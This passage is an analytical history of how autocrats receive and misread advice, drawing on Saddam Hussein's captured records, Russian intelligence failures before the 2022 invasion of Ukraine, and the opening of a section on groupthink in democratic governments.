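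The ruler's preference for mediocre people explains at most part of this gap. Argentina's army forced out officers it repeatedly passed over for promotion, so those with poor grades asked to join the battalion to save their careers, and the general staff accepted them. Secret policemen also carry out orders more than they advise on policy, so the finding is little evidence of how rulers choose ministers.

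Mao's appointments are closer to the case the theory describes. Bai and Zhou's *Mao's last revolution* (2019) studied the biographies of Central Committee members from 1945 to 1982. It found that during the Cultural Revolution competent members were purged and mediocre ones replaced them. Capable young members were especially likely to be purged. Bai and Zhou suggest that they could expect a future under Mao's successor and so put less effort into loyalty to Mao.

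That fits a rival explanation better than Egorov and Sonin's. In Zakharov's model (*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, 2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be, and able ones have less reason to defend a ruler whose successor would also employ them. They can be disloyal by doing nothing while the ruler is in danger, without joining a plot or concealing anything. The same problem can arise without a dictator. Dessein and Garicano's *La Cordata* (2025) models competing political teams whose talented members may leave when their team falls in the polls, which gives a party leader a reason to value loyalists.

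Many autocrats nevertheless promote able people. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, examined the careers of provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. An increase of one standard deviation in a province's economic growth raised a connected leader's chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's, a large difference given that the average chance was 7%. Leaders of slow-growing provinces were unlikely to be promoted, with or without connections.

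Jia and colleagues think that a shared career makes a junior official loyal, which lets the top leaders promote talent without fearing it. The effect was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron and therefore less of a rival. On this account, rulers do face a trade-off between loyalty and competence, but a ruler with a large pool of candidates can find people who are both able and safe. He may also keep able officials in posts far from the top. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) argue in *Does Performance Matter?* that China rewards economic performance more at lower levels of government than near the top, where a capable but disloyal official could do more harm.

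The ruler's own ability may matter too. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a model he built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the deputy may seize power. An incompetent ruler, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, appoints no regular deputy because he cannot count on winning a struggle against one. Most rulers choose someone neither too weak nor too strong, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk appointing an able deputy. Kemal Atatürk governed Turkey for most of his fifteen years in power with İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who succeeded him.

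McMahon and Slantchev reject the premise that fear makes rulers prefer incompetence. According to Scharpf and Gläßel, they argue that a ruler always does best to hire skilled guardians and limit the resources they control. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that Francisco Franco is an awkward case for their own theory, because he brought in competent economic reformers in 1957, nearly two decades after winning Spain's civil war. They argue that he did so after a drastic fall in repression, when, by their theory, he had less to fear from losing power.

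## What Saddam Hussein knew and believed, 1990–2003

Records of appointments can show whom a ruler trusts, but rarely what those people tell him in private or what he makes of it. There is more evidence for Iraq because Saddam Hussein, its ruler from 1979 to 2003, taped many of his meetings. The American-led forces that took Baghdad in April 2003 captured thousands of hours of these recordings and tens of millions of pages of documents. The tapes and documents bear on three decisions that ended badly for him: invading Kuwait in 1990, staying there until a coalition drove his army out in 1991, and how he handled weapons inspectors and the threat of invasion in 2002 and 2003.

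### The captured records and their limits

The American military commissioned the first large study of this material, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). Its researchers used almost 700 of roughly 600,000 captured files and interviewed senior Iraqis, but not Saddam. *Foreign Affairs* published excerpts as *Saddam's Delusions*. Kevin Woods, who led the project, and Mark Stout then used the records in *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010) to work out what Saddam had learned from the 1991 war.

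A separate team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, its last head, writes in *Finding the Truth* that it also tried to explain Saddam's decisions about them. That explanation is in *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 Duelfer report. Two later books are *The Saddam Tapes* (2011), translated transcripts edited by Woods, Stout and David Palkki, and Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a history of Saddam's dealings with the United States.

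The tapes are better evidence than the interviews. Most of the interviewed officials were prisoners who feared prosecution, and many blamed colleagues who were dead or abroad. A general who had shared Saddam's opinion could excuse himself by claiming he had been too frightened to tell him the truth. The documents are incomplete because Saddam gave many of his most important orders by word of mouth, and investigators also found ashes in government offices.

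### The invasion of Kuwait

By 1990 Saddam was president, prime minister, head of the ruling Ba'ath Party and commander of the armed forces, and the intelligence agencies reported directly to him. His officials had learned to be careful about what they told him. In 1982, at a low point in Iraq's war with Iran, he asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. Saddam had him taken away, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. This account comes from one of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's weapons industry. Whether or not every detail is true, senior officials all knew the story.

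Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, knew that his forces were exhausted after eight years of fighting Iran, but he had no part in the decision. The Joint Center concludes that Saddam consulted only his son-in-law. According to the Survey Group, Saddam thought about the invasion for months and then announced it to the Revolutionary Command Council, formally the highest body in the state. The council approved the plan unanimously. One member, Taha Yasin Ramadan, said in captivity that he and the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, had questioned whether Iraq was prepared, but nobody else who was there remembered any objection. Ramadan may have invented his doubts afterwards or expressed them too gently for anyone to notice.

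Saddam already had firm views about the United States. In April 1990 he told Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, that Iraq was ready to fight America and would drive it out of the region. When Arafat pointed out that the Americans had recently toppled Panama's ruler in a single evening, Saddam answered that Panama was nothing compared with Iraq. He acknowledged in the same recorded conversation that the Americans had more aircraft and rockets, but he doubted that they would accept heavy losses. After Iraqi aircraft struck an American warship, the USS *Stark*, by mistake in 1987, he had waited nervously for the American response, which turned out to be a diplomatic note.

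Washington's signals in 1990 did little to dispel Saddam's doubts about American resolve. On 25 July the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told him that her government took no position on Arab border disputes, though she added that it wanted them settled peacefully. Given his doubts, he could have taken this as indifference.

Advice failed here mainly at the first stage, when Saddam chose his advisers. He left out the people who knew most about the army, so they had no chance to report to him, accurately or not.

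### Staying in Kuwait

After the invasion, Khazraji sent Saddam two papers arguing that war with the United States was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. At a meeting on 18 September 1990 he began to explain the technological gap between the two sides, but Saddam lost his temper and ended the meeting before Khazraji finished. Saddam dismissed him before the American attack. These details come from Khazraji, who later defected and had reason to stress his own foresight.

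On a tape from about the same time, Saddam told his closest advisers that he had forbidden his intelligence agencies to draw conclusions about America from newspapers and political commentary. He explained that they would only be repeating what he had read himself, and that such analysis "is my specialty". He added that he had judged the Iranians in the same way, partly by deduction and partly by "invention". Because nobody on the tape was making excuses to an interrogator, it is some of the best evidence that Saddam chose to shut out second opinions.

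The coalition gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. An Iraqi brigadier general recalled that no senior officer dared to propose withdrawal, because that would have implied the invasion was a mistake.

Saddam nevertheless understood that a severe attack was coming. By December the air force was planning to move its aircraft out of reach, and he later sent the best of them to Iran, which kept them. According to PBS (2004), the Duelfer report found that he had also ordered his commanders to use chemical or other such weapons if necessary to protect Baghdad. But he misjudged how the coalition would respond to casualties. Late in January he sent troops across the Saudi border to seize the town of Khafji, after telling their commanders that the coalition was less determined than the Iranians and would collapse if challenged. Coalition aircraft battered the attacking divisions, and coalition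 ground forces retook the town within two days.

Saddam received at least one accurate warning before the war, as Mao had from Peng Dehuai, but rejected it. The failure was therefore in how he interpreted the warning. His treatment of Khazraji then made honest reporting less likely.

### How a defeat became a victory

The coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait but left Saddam in power, and he counted his survival as a victory. Woods and Stout describe this as motivated bias, the tendency to see what one wants to see. Over the next ten years, his officers came to endorse this view in their reports.

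A 1991 study by Iraq's defence ministry found that the coalition's air power had vastly outweighed Iraq's defences. Radar crews had been too afraid of missiles to use their equipment fully, and pilots were often afraid to fly. Even this study claimed that Iraq had shot down between 44 and 150 aircraft, while the coalition's initial count was 38.

At a military conference in November 1995, officers assessed the air war with figures from an American government report. Saddam interrupted to ask why they were using the enemy's numbers. He calculated that the figures implied about 100,000 missile hits by American helicopters, and asked whether anyone had seen that many. He said that admitting such accuracy would demoralise Iraqi soldiers, and ended with an order to "correct the study."

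A month later a Republican Guard officer, Raad Hamdani, told another conference that the gap with the United States was widening. He argued that Iraq should replace its tank formations with light infantry trained for guerrilla war. Saddam pointed at the officers in the room and said that if Hamdani were right, they would all be dead. The next speakers, who had planned to say something similar, changed their talks. Two days later the air force reported that its capability would grow. It had been due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training.

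Hamdani told this story after the war, but he had kept his command and had less to make excuses for than most witnesses. The tape of the November conference supports his account of how Saddam treated unwelcome findings. Hamdani said that "everyone started lying" in 1996 and 1997.

By 2001 Iraqi military intelligence was falsely reporting that the missiles Iraq had fired at Israel in 1991 had hit the defence ministry, the main airport and the Dimona nuclear reactor. Only ten had exploded in populated areas, and they had killed two people directly. Woods and Stout suggest that the claims may have started as Palestinian rumours, so some of the analysts may have believed them.

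The weapons industry had the strongest incentive to lie, because Saddam rewarded promises. He gave inventors money and cars and ordered the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran weapons development, to fund their ideas. One senior official alleged that when Saddam demanded weapons the commission could not build, its leaders told him the work would be easy and later showed him faked designs as proof of progress. The Acronym Institute quotes Duelfer on the "chronic, systemic fear" among Iraq's best scientists.

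Saddam's family hid failures from him too. At the end of 2000 he told his son Qusay, who supervised the Republican Guard, to deal with about seventy broken-down military vehicles. Mechanics took the money and presented the vehicles cleaned and freshly painted. When an inspector asked drivers to move them across the yard, none of the vehicles would start. Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles were working, so he ordered his staff to keep the truth from Saddam.

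### Inspectors and the expected invasion

Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons in March 2003 and was not rebuilding its nuclear programme, according to RFE/RL's summary of the Duelfer report's main conclusion. Saddam appears to have known this. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said Saddam told the Revolutionary Command Council that Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove all doubt because Israel might then attack. Senior officials also told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq wanted the weapons back mainly because of Iran. Saddam was trying to convince the United Nations that Iraq had disarmed, so that it would lift its sanctions, while keeping his neighbours unsure.

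Saddam had good information about his own weapons, but he misjudged which audience was more dangerous. Some of his subordinates knew less. Several senior officials still thought after the war that Iraq might have hidden weapons somewhere, one of them partly because Western governments had sounded so certain.

In late 2002 Saddam decided to give United Nations inspectors full access, and fear now distorted his orders as they were passed down. Staff at the Military Industrialization Commission had spent years hiding things from inspectors on his instructions and did not believe he had changed his mind. Ramadan, by then vice-president, had to speak to them for three hours at a mass meeting. Some factory managers kept obstructing inspectors because they thought Saddam would want it. Ramadan was unsure how much authority he had and sometimes needed three days to reach Saddam. American analysts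 mistook some of Iraq's efforts to remove traces of old weapons for concealment.

Iraqi officials had a good deal of information about the coming invasion. The head of military intelligence said he had learned from his attachés abroad and from the internet that American troops were arriving in Qatar. He also said that most well-informed Iraqis outside the inner circle secretly expected the Americans to occupy the whole country. Yet when another interviewer asked what he had expected, he answered that "we were more interested in Turkey and Iran". The air force commander thought the Americans would conduct some operations in the south and then go home, as in 1991.

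Those who expected worse did not tell Saddam. In December 2002 several Republican Guard commanders, including Hamdani, decided to tell him how unready their forces were. After his secretary stopped them on the way in and instructed them, "You must make him happy," they told Saddam that all was well.

The same month, Qusay and the Guard's chief of staff presented a new plan for defending Baghdad. The map showed rings around the city, and on Saddam's order every unit was to fall back from one ring to the next at the same time. The plan ignored rivers and bridges and assumed that troops could retreat in good order under air attack. Hamdani objected, and Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed it.

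Saddam expected France and Russia to prevent a war through the United Nations. His ambassador in Moscow encouraged this hope in October 2002 by reporting that Russian intelligence contacts had promised firm opposition to any attack. If France and Russia failed, Saddam thought, the Americans would bomb Iraq, and if they did invade, casualties would stop them. He thought they might at worst occupy the south.

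His conduct suggests he meant what he said. He had aircraft buried in the sand to save them for later and forbade commanders to blow up bridges without his approval. After the 1991 war, wrecked bridges had slowed the troops he sent to crush an uprising in the south, and he wanted to be able to move quickly against another. On 30 March 2003, when American tanks were about a hundred miles from Baghdad, his secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

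### Fear or prior belief

All this may have happened because fear cut Saddam off from the facts, or because he had plenty of facts and drew the wrong conclusions from them. He listened to the BBC and Voice of America in Arabic, and his agencies collected Western studies, including "Next Stop Iraq" by the American analyst Kenneth Pollack. He knew that his air force was too weak to fight, so he hid it. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) who dealt with senior Iraqis in the 1990s recalls that they repeatedly asked how to restore relations with Washington, and that Saddam never forgot that the United States was the power that mattered most.

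His theory of American weakness was also based on real events. The United States had left Vietnam after losing about 58,000 dead, whereas Iraq, by Hamdani's count, had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. It had withdrawn from Somalia after a far smaller loss. In 1991 it had stopped well short of Baghdad, and afterwards it answered his provocations with air strikes. It was also reasonable for him to see rebellion as the greatest threat, since uprisings had nearly brought him down in 1991 and he had survived several attempted coups since. But he failed to see how much the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what Washington was prepared to do.

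His ideas about Israel had much less basis in fact. He told his entourage that Jews had conspired against Baghdad since the Mongols sacked it in the thirteenth century. In 2001 his General Security Directorate warned him that the cartoon character Pokémon was a Zionist plot and that its name meant "I am Jewish" in Hebrew. The officers who wrote this may have believed it, or they may have written it because they knew he liked to read such things.

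The order of events suggests that Saddam's prior beliefs were the original cause of his misjudgments. He scorned American resolve in April 1990 and dismissed Khazraji's warning that autumn, years before the date Hamdani gives for the start of widespread lying. Officials already feared Saddam, as the health minister's story shows, but candid reports could still reach him and did not change his mind.

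Fear mattered more later, because it removed whatever might have corrected Saddam. During the war with Iran he had toured army units and asked pointed questions, but by 1998 he had largely stopped and relied on written reports. If commanders said their troops were ready whether or not it was true, their reports contained no information about readiness, and he had only his own theory to go on. Woods and Stout similarly argue that he punished those who contradicted him, and that the constant agreement that followed must have convinced him of his own genius.

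### What a frank adviser could have changed

A frank adviser would have had the best chance of influencing Saddam in the summer of 1990, before he committed himself in public. Khazraji could have told him about the state of the army, if asked. Nobody could have told him for certain what the United States would do, so the most honest advice would have been that it might well fight and that Iraq would lose if it did. Saddam had told Arafat that he welcomed such a fight, so the warning that Iraq would lose would have mattered more than the warning that the United States might fight, but he was less inclined to believe it.

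By the autumn Khazraji had given Saddam frank advice, and Saddam had dismissed him. A second adviser who repeated Khazraji's arguments would probably have been dismissed too, since Saddam cared less about losing a battle than about staying in power. By that standard, staying in Kuwait was not a complete failure, because he ruled for another twelve years. He might have listened to a warning that defeat could set off a rebellion at home. Defeat did set off uprisings in March 1991, and he later described them as the gravest threat his regime had faced.

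Better military advice would not have saved Saddam in 2003. Hamdani wanted to fight inside the cities, which the Joint Center thinks would have caused many more coalition casualties without changing the result. A human or AI adviser that Qusay could not silence might have told Saddam how few of his vehicles worked, but Saddam was relying on American reluctance to invade rather than on the vehicles.

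Frank advice about Washington could have helped Saddam more if it had come early. Woods and Stout think that in 2002 he could reasonably have sought an agreement with the United States that left him in power. Washington would probably have refused, since it had been trying to remove him for years, and by the end of 2002 few people outside Iraq believed what he said about weapons. Saddam would also have had to accept that the 1991 war was a poor guide to what was coming. Aziz came closest to telling him so. In 2002 he persuaded Saddam to cut some of the language in a draft speech that said the United States would not attack, but a month before the invasion Saddam returned to that claim in public.

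## Russian intelligence before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its planners expected to occupy Kyiv within three days and finish the main fighting within ten. Russian troops abandoned the attack on Kyiv after about five weeks, and the war was still going on in the summer of 2026. The miscalculation resembles Saddam Hussein's but is harder to trace, because Vladimir Putin is still in power and nobody has captured his archives. Most of what outsiders know about the advice he received comes from Ukraine and its allies.

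### Sources and their reliability

The most detailed accounts come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022) was published nine days before the invasion, so hindsight did not shape its account of Russian preparations. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) draws on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's General Staff. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general who took part in wartime decisions, and he and his colleagues call the study testimony rather than scholarship because many of its sources are secret. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) relies on captured material and interviews with Ukrainian intelligence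 officers. Watling and his colleagues checked many of their conclusions with agencies in other countries.

In August 2022, the Washington Post published Miller and Belton's investigation *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed*. It drew on Ukrainian and Western officials and on documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained.

The captured orders are good evidence of what Russian planners expected. The evidence of what Putin read or heard is much weaker, because it comes from Ukrainian officers who were watching his agencies from outside. Ukraine also gains from portraying Russian intelligence as incompetent, and Western governments gain if Putin distrusts his advisers.

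### What the FSB collected

The Federal Security Service (FSB) is Russia's domestic security agency and the main successor to the Soviet KGB. Its Fifth Service, led by General Sergei Beseda, also spies on former Soviet states. In July 2021 the Fifth Service expanded its Ukraine team from about 20 officers to about 200 and made it a separate unit, the Ninth Directorate. Ukrainian officials first assumed the new unit would spread disinformation. By December it was running wargames with Russia's airborne forces and listing Ukrainians who might help or resist an occupation.

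The Ninth Directorate belonged to a department that, according to RUSI's *The Kaleidoscopic Campaigning of Russia's Special Services*, both analysed target countries and decided what agents there should do. The directorate's officers were therefore planning an occupation of Ukraine while their own department assessed the country. An analyst who concluded that the occupation would fail would have been criticising colleagues' work.

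The FSB also commissioned opinion polls. Ukrainian authorities showed some of them to Reynolds and Watling, who describe the results in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*. In February 2022, 27% of Ukrainians trusted the presidency, 11% the parliament and 8% the political parties. 40% said they would not defend the country against an invasion, and about half of those planned to "adapt and survive". But 68% trusted the army, and 51% thought it could repel an invasion. People in Kyiv had much more faith in civil society than people elsewhere did.

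An earlier poll gave clearer evidence that Ukrainians would resist. In January a polling company with close ties to the FSB asked Ukrainians whether they were prepared to defend their country if necessary, and 48% said yes, according to the news site Hollanews's summary of the Post's investigation. That would be about 14 million of Ukraine's roughly 30 million adults. If only one in twenty of them had meant it, Ukraine would have gained some 700,000 defenders. Russia's plan assumed that Ukraine could raise 40,000 extra troops, apparently because the planners thought the war would end before Ukraine could mobilise more.

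The polls seem to have measured opinion reasonably well, but they could not show how Ukrainians would feel once Russian missiles were landing, when a voter who despised parliament could still fight for the country. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* describes the main flaw in the FSB's research as treating prewar discontent with the government as a guide to wartime attitudes.

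### Agents who were useful until the invasion

Russian intelligence had recruited senior Ukrainians who ran networks of their own. Many people lower in these networks thought they were doing favours for a Ukrainian official and did not know Russia was involved. In the autumn of 2021, agents began taking short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where they met their Russian handlers.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused Andriy Derkach, a member of parliament, of taking $3–4 million a month from Russian military intelligence to set up private security firms that would help Russian troops control towns. It also arrested one of its own generals, Oleg Kulinich, whom prosecutors accused of suppressing intelligence about the coming attack from Crimea. Both accusations come from a government at war, though the United States had already sanctioned Derkach as a Russian agent in 2020.

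The networks had some success. At the Chornobyl nuclear plant, the head of security advised the Ukrainian guards to surrender, and Russian forces took the site within two hours without a fight. Similar things happened across southern Ukraine. Elsewhere, many agents stopped answering their handlers. Watling and colleagues attribute this to a change in what Russia asked of its agents. A police officer might sell information to another official for a little money, but he was less likely to sell information that would guide tanks into his own city.

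The FSB seems to have overestimated how many of its agents would actively help an invasion. The agents had probably exaggerated their own influence, since Russia was paying them and they had an incentive to do so. Former ministers and security chiefs who had fled Ukraine after the 2014 revolution were also living in Moscow, and they could hope to return to power if Russia invaded. Some of the distortion therefore began before any Russian official had written a report.

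### A plan known to very few people

A small group in the intelligence services and the presidential administration drew up the invasion plan, with support from the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov. Under the plan, Russian forces would destroy Ukraine's air defences and race to Kyiv, where special units would kill or capture the country's leaders. Pro-Russian members of parliament would then form a "Movement for Peace" and order people to stop resisting. If a region refused, Russia would cut off its electricity, water and money.

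The preparations show how confident the planners were. Miller and Belton report that in the last days before the invasion the FSB told its informants to get out of Kyiv but leave their house keys behind. Its support staff had rented flats near the sites that Russian special forces were supposed to seize. According to a schedule captured from the 1st Guards Tank Army, its task after ten days would be to destroy "individual scattered units" of the Ukrainian army.

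Even deputy heads of branches within the General Staff learned only days beforehand that Russia planned to invade and occupy Ukraine. Combat units received their orders only hours before crossing the border. This secrecy helped the Russians deceive Ukraine about where the main attack would come, and north of Kyiv they outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one. It also kept the plan from logistics officers and other specialists who might have noticed that there were too few troops for so many lines of attack.

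Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had independently tested the invasion plan. It contained no fallback and no points at which commanders would decide whether to change course. They consider this failure to ask what would happen if an assumption proved wrong much more important than the FSB's misjudgement of Ukrainian society. They also think the plan could have succeeded if Russian forces had carried it out competently.

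Political direction may also have weakened the military planning. *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022) argues that a decision probably made at the highest political level changed how the General Staff prepared. In Russian military theory, a "special military operation", the Kremlin's name for the invasion, is a conflict below the level of war, so the General Staff's methods for opening a major war, including destroying enemy air defences, did not apply.

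### Putin's beliefs and his isolation

Putin had strong views on Ukraine long before the Ninth Directorate existed. In his March 2014 speech on the annexation of Crimea, he called Russians and Ukrainians one people. He developed the idea in an essay in July 2021, the same month the FSB enlarged its Ukraine team. He argued that historical mistakes had divided a single civilisation and that hostile foreign powers controlled the government in Kyiv. If he was right, most Ukrainians had little reason to fight for that government.

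The Covid pandemic reduced the number of people who could challenge these views in person. From 2020 many visitors had to quarantine before meeting Putin, and he held many meetings by video. When CIA director William Burns came to Moscow in November 2021 to warn against an invasion, he spoke to Putin by telephone because Putin was staying in Sochi during a wave of infections.

Isolation would have increased the influence of people Putin already trusted. The Russian investigative outlet iStories, in a translation published by the Pulitzer Center, reported that he relied mostly on former colleagues, including the Fifth Service, when he decided to invade. Egorov and Sonin, whose theory of mediocre advisers uses this invasion as its main example, describe a longer trend in which Putin, over a quarter of a century, came to depend more on old personal connections than on professional officials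 and gave senior government posts to seven of his former bodyguards. The pandemic may have made his circle smaller, but it did not create the circle or his beliefs.

### The Security Council meeting of 21 February 2022

Three days before the invasion, Russian television showed Putin asking his Security Council whether Russia should recognise Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine, as independent states. The council includes the heads of the intelligence services, the senior ministers and the leaders of parliament. Its members sat in rows, well away from Putin's desk, and walked to a lectern one at a time to answer. Nobody who spoke on camera opposed recognition.

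Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service (SVR), suggested giving the West a last chance to press Kyiv into a settlement. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin stammered and said he supported making the two regions part of Russia, and Putin replied that this was not the question.

King's College London's *What does the war in Ukraine tell us about Russian intelligence* and The Cipher Brief's *Russia's Intelligence Services After the War* treat the exchange as a public humiliation. It shows that one of Russia's most senior intelligence officials was afraid to give the wrong answer in front of Putin. But it is poor evidence of how decisions were made, because the meeting was staged for television when Russian forces were already in position, and the council did not discuss a full invasion.

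### Competing explanations

The best-known explanation is that the FSB told Putin what he wanted to hear, which puts the failure at the reporting stage. Ukrainian and Western officials told the Post that the FSB had repeatedly assured the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome a new government. Its analysts either did not understand how strongly Ukraine would respond or understood but did not report it. It is unclear whether the January poll reached the Kremlin. RUSI notes that in his televised address before the invasion, Putin described Ukraine's failures of government in ways that resembled the FSB's survey results, so he may have seen some of them. But he could also have learned from the newspapers that Ukrainians had little trust in their politicians.

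Some of the FSB's errors may have come from incompetence rather than flattery, and incompetent officers would have misled Putin even if he had rewarded honesty. *IStories* (2022), Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of the iStories investigation, describes the Fifth Service's officers as generally incompetent and known for "selling air", or passing off worthless information as reliable. A leaked letter attributed to an FSB analyst suggests that analysts could not tell their superiors the truth, but nobody has confirmed that the letter is genuine.

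Another explanation is that nobody consulted the people who could have corrected the plan. A ruler can be badly informed in this way even if no official lies to him. This explanation places the failure at the first stage, the choice of advisers, and has the firmest evidence, because the captured orders show how late Russian units learned of the invasion. According to Watling and colleagues, the intelligence services also seem to have been ordered to prepare an occupation by a certain date rather than to judge whether it would work. Saddam similarly left his chief of staff out of the decision to invade Kuwait.

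There is also some evidence that Putin received sound warnings and rejected them, as Stalin did before the German attack of 1941. That would be a failure in how he read his reports. Watling and colleagues write that senior intelligence officials recommended delaying the invasion until the summer because Russia had not yet destabilised Ukraine from within. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* attributes this recommendation to Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, and says that Putin refused. If this is true, Naryshkin's hesitation on television may have reflected real doubts. But asking for a delay is much weaker than warning that Ukrainians would fight, and the officials may still have believed in the plan.

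Clearer warnings were public. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had served in the General Staff, wrote in a Moscow military weekly that nobody in Ukraine would welcome the Russian army and that air strikes would not win a quick victory. Egorov and Sonin, citing other research, write that Putin ignored military and foreign policy experts, in public and in private, unless they fully supported the war.

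In Moscow, Burns and the American ambassador told Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, that they knew of the invasion plans and that the West would respond severely. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by Geopolitic.ro (2023), Burns took Patrushev's reaction to mean that he believed Russia's army could achieve what it wanted. The Kremlin had reasons to be confident. When Russia massed troops on the border in the spring of 2021, Western governments correctly judged that the force was not ready to invade. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think Moscow concluded from this that it could bring up the missing units faster than the West could respond.

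Putin may also have known the risks and accepted them, in which case the error was in his decision. A person directly involved told BBC's *Ukraine* that Putin felt he had "a closing window of opportunity". Ukraine's army was improving and its ties with the West were growing, so a ruler determined to control the country had reason to act soon. But a leader who expected serious resistance would normally prepare for it. Putin had no fallback, which suggests that he misjudged the odds, though it doesn't show whether his own beliefs or other people's reports misled him.

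Finally, many people outside Russia made part of the same mistake. According to Watling in *Why didn't Ukraine fall?*, a week before the invasion the American government was certain that Russia would attack Kyiv and take it in 72 hours, and the Russian presidential administration agreed. French and German officials thought Russia was bluffing, while the Ukrainian government expected a limited offensive in the east. This explanation does not require advice to have failed at any stage in a way peculiar to autocracies. An honest adviser, human or AI, using the best available estimates of the two armies would probably have told Putin that he could take Kyiv.

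Western analysts, however, expected Russia to fight a deliberate campaign that would cut railways and supply lines and destroy Ukrainian units. Russia instead sent columns down the roads, believing that few Ukrainians would resist. Many outsiders also doubted that Russia could hold what it took. Watling and Reynolds called an invasion "a major gamble" because of the risk of a long insurgency, and Watling expected a gruelling fight in Ukraine's cities. The shared error therefore explains why Putin thought he could reach Kyiv, but not why he thought he could govern Ukraine afterwards.

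These explanations are compatible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. There is good evidence that Putin had few planners and that nobody tested their assumptions. Claims about flattering reports come mostly from anonymous officials on the other side. Putin had publicly said that Ukrainians were not a separate people well before the FSB began its final surveys, and this belief probably influenced whom he consulted and what he asked them to do.

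### What has reached Putin since the invasion

The FSB does not seem to have faced serious consequences for the failure. Early reports said that Putin had put Beseda under house arrest, but American officials later told the Post that they had seen no evidence of anyone being held to account. The Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov, who had reported the infighting, told RFE/RL that the Kremlin wanted it to look as though no one had been punished, because officially everything was going to plan. Whether or not anyone was punished, the failure would be hard to investigate while the Kremlin could not admit it.

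On 30 March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about the army's performance because they were afraid to tell him the truth. The Kremlin denied it, and the United States released no evidence. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that news from the front passed through the FSB and the Security Council's staff before it reached Putin, often several days late.

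The army's own reports are also unreliable. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the army rewards dishonest reporting and tends to reinforce failed attacks unless a higher headquarters changes the orders. Russian missiles have hit sites that had not been military installations for years. Watling and colleagues take this as a sign that military intelligence is under pressure to produce targets even when it has no current information. They also found that the intelligence services exaggerate their prospects and then blame failures on the scale of the enemy's efforts. The services compete for Putin's favour, so one that reported its own mistakes would be helping its rivals.

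A more recent case is easier to check. On 20 November 2025 Gerasimov told Putin on television that Russian forces had captured the town of Kupiansk. On 12 December Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, released a video of himself at the entrance to the town. Putin kept insisting that Russia held it. The episode shows that Putin receives false reports, but it does not show whether he believes them, because he may have repeated the claim for its usefulness in negotiations.

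At least some bad news has evidently reached Putin. In 2022 Russia gave up its attack on Kyiv, called up 300,000 reservists and withdrew from the city of Kherson, and he would hardly have approved these steps if he had thought the war was going well.

In August 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued in Moscow that Russia's military and economic position was getting worse and that it should make a deal soon. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026), Putin had set aside time to meet him but decided against it after hearing what Ratcliffe had told the heads of Russia's intelligence services. The report relies on a single anonymous source close to the Kremlin. If it is accurate, Putin's officials did pass on the message. Putin also had reason to discount it, since it came from an adversary that wanted him to settle.

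## Groupthink in democratic governments

Democratic governments also blunder as Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin did, so fear of the ruler cannot be the only cause of bad advice. An American official who tells the president that his plan will fail may lose influence or a job, but not his freedom or his life. Yet in 1961 the United States sent a small force to Cuba under a plan that several of its own officials doubted, and in 2002 American and British intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

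### The Bay of Pigs

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* reports that within a week the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warned that the plan did not assure success. In February they gave it a "fair chance" if enough Cubans rose in support, but noted that they had only second- and third-hand information about the exiles' fighting ability.

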